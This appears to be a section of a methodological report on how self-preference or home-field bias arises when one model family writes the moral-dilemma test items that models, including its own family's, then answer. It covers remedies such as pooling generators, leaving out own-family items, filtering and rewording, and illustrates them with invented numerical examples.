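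Kaplan also recommends a null test, which compares two samples from the same model to check that the measured difference is close to zero. Here, one generator could write two sets of dilemmas from the same seeds, and the researcher could calculate the contrast as if the second set came from the other family. A result far from zero would indicate a fault in the method. If the researcher finds no advantage in the real comparison, they should report how large an advantage the study could have missed. With 1,400 dilemmas per cell, the margin of error is about 2 points either way.

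### Who invents the conflict and who words it

A researcher can test whether an advantage comes from phrasing or content by splitting the writing into two stages. Each generator first turns a seed into a plain list of facts: the people involved, what they know, what is at stake and the two possible actions. Each generator then writes a finished dilemma from each list, so each seed produces four versions. The table shows an invented result that fits the earlier example, with A's lead over B in percentage points.

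| Source of the facts | A's wording | B's wording |
|---|---|---|
| A's facts | 8 | 6 |
| B's facts | 0 | −2 |

Changing the wording from A's to B's lowers A's lead by 2 points, and changing the facts lowers it by 8. The average advantage is half of each drop, so wording contributes 1 point of the 5-point contrast and facts contribute 4. With all four versions, a researcher can also see whether A's wording helps A more when the facts are also A's.

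This doesn't require more dilemmas in total. If the dilemmas are independent, four sets of 700 measure each effect as precisely as two sets of 1,400 measure the single contrast. But familiar phrasing seems likely to add only a point or so in fluent English, and a study with 2,800 dilemmas would probably miss an effect that small.

The two stages may not be fully separate, because a generator may add a fact while wording a dilemma, as GPT-4.1 did in RoleConflictBench's delivery story. To check for this, people who haven't seen the original list could write down the facts in each finished dilemma, and the researcher could then discard any dilemma whose facts differ from the list. The study may also find no content effect because the seeds already specify the stakes and the actions, which leaves the generator little content to choose.

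### Does the value ranking move?

A respondent can be equally consistent on two sets of dilemmas and still favour different values in each. To test for this, the researcher measures which value the respondent chooses, such as privacy over care, instead of how consistent its choices are. The seed determines which value each action serves, and people who don't know which model wrote the dilemma confirm that the actions in the finished version still serve those values. The invented results below show the percentage of choices that favour privacy.

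| Respondents | On A's dilemmas | On B's dilemmas | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | 75 | 55 | 20 |
| Family B | 72 | 52 | 20 |
| Family C, which wrote nothing | 70 | 55 | 15 |

All three families choose privacy more often on A's dilemmas, so A seems to write conflicts in which privacy is the more attractive choice. This would distort any value ranking based on A's dilemmas alone, but it isn't a home-field effect.

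The contrast between A and B is zero because the rate at which each chooses privacy differs by 20 points between the sets. C's rate differs by only 15. If C is neutral, A's models choose privacy 5 points more often than expected on their own family's dilemmas, and B's models choose it 5 points less often than expected on theirs. These opposite effects cancel in the contrast. Consistency scores are less prone to this problem because a family match would usually be expected to raise them, but a match need not move every family towards the same value. A study of preferences therefore needs a separate $\delta$ for each family and each value, as well as neutral respondents or anchor items.

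Privacy also beats care in every cell of the table, so the order of the values alone would show no change. The researcher should compare the percentages or ratings behind the ranking. Some differences between generators will be due to chance, and the researcher can estimate their size by splitting each generator's dilemmas into random halves and comparing the ratings from each half. If ratings from two halves of the same set differ about as much as ratings from halves of different sets, the choice of generator has made little difference.

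Detecting a 10-point shift in one family's choices between two values takes about 800 dilemmas per cell when those choices are close to evenly split, though sharing dilemmas between cells may reduce that number. The 16 values in LitmusValues form 120 pairs. Testing every pair at the usual 5 per cent threshold would produce about six false alarms even if the generator had no effect. Researchers can either test a few pairs named in advance or test them all and correct for the number of comparisons.

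## What can be done once an advantage is found?

Having several model families write the items reduces a home-field advantage more than any other remedy researchers have measured. Dropping the items written by each respondent's own family removes the advantage entirely but can introduce a larger error. Filtering and rewording items have had modest effects. These measurements come from tests of ability, translation and judging, so nobody yet knows how well the remedies work on dilemmas.

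### Leaving out own-family items

The easiest correction is to recalculate each model's score without the items its own family wrote, as Kamiński and colleagues did for their ranking of software agents. This requires no new dilemmas and removes family matches from every score, but models from different families are then scored on different items.

In the invented two-by-two example, A would be scored only on B's items, where it got 78 per cent, and B only on A's items, where it got 76 per cent. A would then lead by 2 points, compared with an average of 3 over both sets, because it would be scored only on the slightly harder items. A bigger difference in difficulty would cause a bigger error. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 23.3 per cent of the agent tasks that came from Claude models and 41.8 per cent of the others. Leaving out the Claude tasks therefore raised its score, but perhaps only because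 those tasks were hard for every model.

Leaving out own-family dilemmas can distort value rankings even more. In the earlier invented example about privacy, family A's models would score 55 per cent and family B's 72 per cent. B's models would seem to favour privacy by 17 points more than A's, even though A's models choose it 3 points more often on each family's dilemmas.

If three or more families write dilemmas, the researcher can compare two families using only the dilemmas that neither of them wrote. But each pair is then compared on a different set of dilemmas, so the ranking could be circular, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. The regression in the previous section avoids this because it estimates each respondent's general consistency, $a_r$, from all the answers at once.

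Kamiński and colleagues published every model's result on every task, so anyone could adjust their ranking in this way. Seven of their 24 models come from families that produced no tasks, so their scores could be used to estimate how difficult each task is. But the best of the seven solved only 22.5 per cent of the tasks, which makes their scores a poor guide to which tasks are hard for a strong model.

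### Pooling several generators

Yuan and colleagues designed a procedure, Silencer, that makes three repairs to the questions and then combines questions from several generators:

- **Shared attributes.** Each generator lists ways in which questions could vary, such as topic or number of reasoning steps. It then sees all the generators' lists, merges them, and writes questions from the merged list.
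- **Cross-paraphrasing.** A randomly chosen generator rewords each question without changing its meaning. The draw includes the question's author, so with seven generators about one question in seven keeps its author's style.
- **Label calibration.** All the generators answer each question. The author reads their answers and reasoning before deciding on the final answer key.

The last stage decides how many questions to take from each generator. It starts with equal weights and calculates every model's score on the weighted pool. It then measures how closely the models' scores on each generator's questions correlate with their scores on the pool, and makes the new weights proportional to those correlations. If three generators' correlations are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, their new weights are 37.5, 37.5 and 25 per cent. The new weights change the pooled scores, so the calculation repeats until the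 weights settle. In symbols, model $i$ has the pooled score

$$\bar{x}_i = \sum_j \alpha_j x_i^{\,j}, \qquad \alpha_j \propto \max\left(0,\ \text{corr}(x^{\,j}, \bar{x})\right),$$

where $x_i^{\,j}$ is its score on generator $j$'s questions and $\alpha_j$ is that generator's weight. Yuan and colleagues also add a tiny constant so that no weight is exactly zero.

Across three tasks and two methods of writing questions, Silencer reduced average self-bias from 0.113 to about 0.01. The correlation between models' scores on the generated benchmark and on a human-written one rose from 0.655 to 0.833. The procedure used about 30 per cent more tokens, the units developers charge by for model output.

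Yuan and colleagues tested the parts separately with the better of the two writing methods. The table averages their results over the three tasks.

| Version | Self-bias | Correlation with human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| One generator, no repairs | 0.104 | 0.705 |
| Shared attributes only | 0.100 | 0.712 |
| Cross-paraphrasing only | 0.098 | 0.710 |
| Label calibration only | 0.090 | 0.731 |
| All three repairs | 0.082 | 0.738 |
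| All three, pooled equally | 0.016 | 0.833 |
| All three, pooled with weights | 0.007 | 0.863 |

Pooling accounts for about two thirds of the fall in bias, the three repairs together for less than a quarter, and the weights for the rest. No version in the comparison pools unrepaired questions, so the repairs may add very little to pooling.

Pooling reduces the bias mostly by dilution. If a model gains only on its own questions, and those make up one seventh of the test, its gain on the whole test is one seventh as large. The bias in mathematics after the three repairs was 0.100, so dilution alone would leave 0.033 with three generators and 0.014 with seven. Yuan and colleagues measured 0.031 and 0.008, in what appears to be the same task. Their figures are lower partly because the other generators also gain, which raises the average they compare each model with.

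### Pooling dilemmas

If models in the same family share the advantage, dilution depends on the number of families rather than the number of generators. Three of Silencer's seven generators are related to Qwen, so a Qwen model could have an advantage on three sevenths of the questions. A dilemma study should therefore take an equal share of its dilemmas from each family. Suppose four families each write a quarter of the dilemmas, and models gain 5 points of consistency on dilemmas from their own family. Each family would then gain an average of 1.25 points over a model from outside the four, and nothing over the other three.

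Shared attributes had the smallest effect on ability tests, but they may matter more for dilemmas, where the generator's choice of stakes can change the answer. The merged list could specify how serious the harm is, whether it is reversible, and whether one of the actions is to do nothing. Each generator would then be less able to set stakes that make the choice easy for its own family.

Label calibration transfers less well. A researcher could use it to check the labels for the value each action serves, but the model that wrote the dilemma makes the final decision and would probably keep its own label when no label is plainly wrong. It would be safer to have models from every family label the actions, keep only the dilemmas on which they agree, and report how many were removed.

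Weighting the generators equally is probably best. Silencer gives a generator less weight when its questions produce an unusual ranking of the models, which makes sense if there is one true ranking of ability. But a generator of dilemmas may produce an unusual ranking because its dilemmas cover conflicts that the others' don't. Silencer's weighting also needs many generators to work well. With three, it reduced the bias only from 0.031 to 0.030.

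### What can replace the human benchmark?

The correlation of 0.833 compares models' scores on two tests, and a researcher can calculate such a correlation without knowing any correct answers. For dilemmas, the researcher could compare scores on the pooled set with scores on dilemmas that people wrote, using either consistency rates or the ratings that a model's choices give to each value. The result would mean less than it does in mathematics, because a human mathematics benchmark is a standard only by virtue of its right answers, and human-written dilemmas just reflect different authors' choices about which conflicts to present. A high correlation would be evidence that the results don't depend much on who wrote the dilemmas, but a low one wouldn't show which set was at fault.

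In *Language Model Council* (2024), twenty models together wrote a test based on interpersonal conflicts, responded to it and judged one another's responses. The resulting rankings separated the models more clearly, were more robust and agreed better with human evaluations than those of any single model judge. The agreement with human evaluations is stronger evidence about the judging than the clarity and stability of the rankings, because a bias shared by all twenty models would also be stable.

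The most direct check on a pooled set of dilemmas is to estimate the same-family contrast again and report its margin of error. The researcher can also leave out each family's dilemmas in turn and test whether respondents' behavior on the rest predicts their behavior on the omitted ones. Both checks are easy to pass if nearly every respondent is consistent, so a study should also report how widely respondents' scores differ before and after the repair.

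### Filtering out repetitive items

Xu and colleagues tried to reduce the bias in their translation tests by selecting each generator's most varied texts. They measured similarity with chrF, which scores how many short character sequences two texts share. For each text, they averaged the chrF scores for the five most similar texts by the same generator. From 200 texts per generator, they selected the 50 with the highest averages, the 50 with the lowest, and 50 at random. The same independent program as before scored the translations, and negative numbers again mean a self-advantage.

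| Texts kept | Gemini | GPT | Claude | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 most repetitive | −0.240 | −0.296 | −0.205 | −0.247 |
| 50 at random | −0.207 | −0.240 | −0.053 | −0.167 |
| 50 least repetitive | −0.170 | −0.195 | 0.045 | −0.107 |

Xu and colleagues emphasise the difference between the top and bottom rows, which is statistically significant for all three models. But a researcher who didn't filter would have something like the random set, not the most repetitive one. Compared with the random set, filtering reduces the average bias by 0.06 of a place, or about a third. Xu and colleagues also call Claude's reduction more modest than the others', although at 0.250 it is the largest of the three.

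The filter helped less when the generator also graded the translations, and it doesn't stop a judge from favouring its own translations. The average bias shrank from −0.405 on the random texts to −0.372 on the least repetitive ones, and GPT's bias became slightly worse.

These texts were in Bemba and Aymara. Generators repeat themselves less in English, so the same filter would probably do little for English dilemmas. It could also miss dilemmas that share few words but present the same conflict, such as a hospital story and a school story with the same considerations and mild consequences. A better filter would describe each dilemma by its considerations, stakes and options, and limit how many dilemmas share a combination. It should also keep the number of dilemmas for each pair of values fixed, so that filtering doesn't change the value ranking by itself.

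### Rewording by another model

Cross-paraphrasing is the only direct test of how rewording questions affects the question writer's advantage. It lowered the bias from 0.121 to 0.107 in mathematics and from 0.080 to 0.076 in language understanding, but made no difference in commonsense reasoning.

Rewording has a larger effect on judges. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), rewriting answers in a different style reduced a measure of self-preference from 18.7 to 7.2 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B and from 8.4 to 5.9 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* reduced self-preference by replacing only two words per answer with synonyms. Neither change eliminated the preference, and some of what remained probably came from the content of the answers.

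Reworded text also keeps many signs of its author. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a program to identify which of five chat models had written a text, with 97.1 per cent accuracy. Accuracy stayed above 90 per cent when another model rephrased or translated the texts. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, repeated the exercise with eight newer models. Accuracy fell from 81.4 to 71.9 per cent after a model paraphrased the whole text, and to 55.9 per cent after the researchers also removed formatting, punctuation and the opening and closing words. Guessing would give 12.5 per cent. Rewording therefore doesn't make a text neutral, although a model answering the dilemmas may not benefit from patterns that a specially trained program can detect.

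In the dilemma about Nadia and her flatmate, a rewriter might change "has hardly left his room" to "rarely comes out of his room", but the stakes, the options and the missing facts would stay the same. A researcher could ask a model from each family which facts it would want before choosing, then add any that are missing. Nobody seems to have tested this. The extra facts might settle the dilemma, so people would have to check that both actions were still defensible.

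The model that rewords the dilemmas adds its own style, as Xu and colleagues warn. If a GPT model rewords every dilemma, the phrasing throughout the test may resemble that of the GPT respondents. The rewriter should therefore come from a family that the study doesn't test, and someone should check that it hasn't changed the facts of the dilemmas.

### Priorities that all the generators share

Suppose that a neutral respondent would choose privacy in 55 per cent of the conflicts that people write. Every generator makes privacy more attractive by $s$ points, and generator $g$ adds a further tilt of $t_g$. On a pool from $G$ generators, the respondent chooses privacy at a rate of

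$$55 + s + \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g} t_g.$$

If $s$ is 10 and four generators have tilts of 6, −2, −4 and 0, the rate is 65 per cent. The tilts cancel, but the shared 10 points remain however many generators the researcher adds. Silencer's weights wouldn't remove them either, because no generator stands out from the pool. The same-family contrast wouldn't detect them, because they affect every family's dilemmas equally.

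Models seem to share many preferences about text. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found that models had a large preference for model-written text but no detectable extra preference for their own. It also cites a study by Ross and colleagues of how AI search engines choose web content, in which Gemini, GPT and Claude shared 79 to 84 per cent of their preference rules. These are preferences between texts, not moral priorities. If the models that generate dilemmas share moral priorities to a similar degree, only human-written anchor items could reveal it.

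### If a study can afford only one generator

If a study uses only one model to generate its dilemmas, that model should come from a family the study doesn't test. This requires no extra resources and rules out a family match, although a respondent trained on the generator's output might still benefit. If every suitable generator shares a family with a respondent, RankJudge and RoleConflictBench suggest that an untested model from a respondent's family is a safer choice than a respondent itself.

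The researcher can also limit what the generator decides. *SOMA* (2026), a benchmark of how well models understand body movement in first-person video, discloses that it used Gemini 2.5 Flash both to write questions and as a respondent. Gemini only filled in fixed templates, and set rules produced the right and wrong answers from existing annotations of the videos. The researchers also removed questions that Gemini and at least one other model could answer without seeing the video. For dilemmas, people could fix the conflict, the stakes and the two actions, and leave only the wording to the model. The filter is less suitable to copy, because it selects questions using a respondent's own answers.

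The paper should name the exact version of the generator, include its prompts, and report whether any respondent's answers affected which dilemmas were kept. Tables should mark the respondents from the generator's family and show how often they refused or hedged. Publishing every dilemma with every respondent's choice would let other researchers add a second generator later.

A paper that claims one model is more consistent than another should state, beside the result, how large a home-field advantage would account for the lead. If a Claude model is consistent on 84 per cent of Claude-written dilemmas and a GPT model on 80 per cent, an advantage of 4 points would account for all of it. The paper should also limit its claim to dilemmas written by the Claude model it used as the generator. If there is money for a small check, comparing 250 dilemmas from a GPT generator with 250 from the Claude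 generator, using the same seeds, should be enough to detect an advantage of about 5 points.
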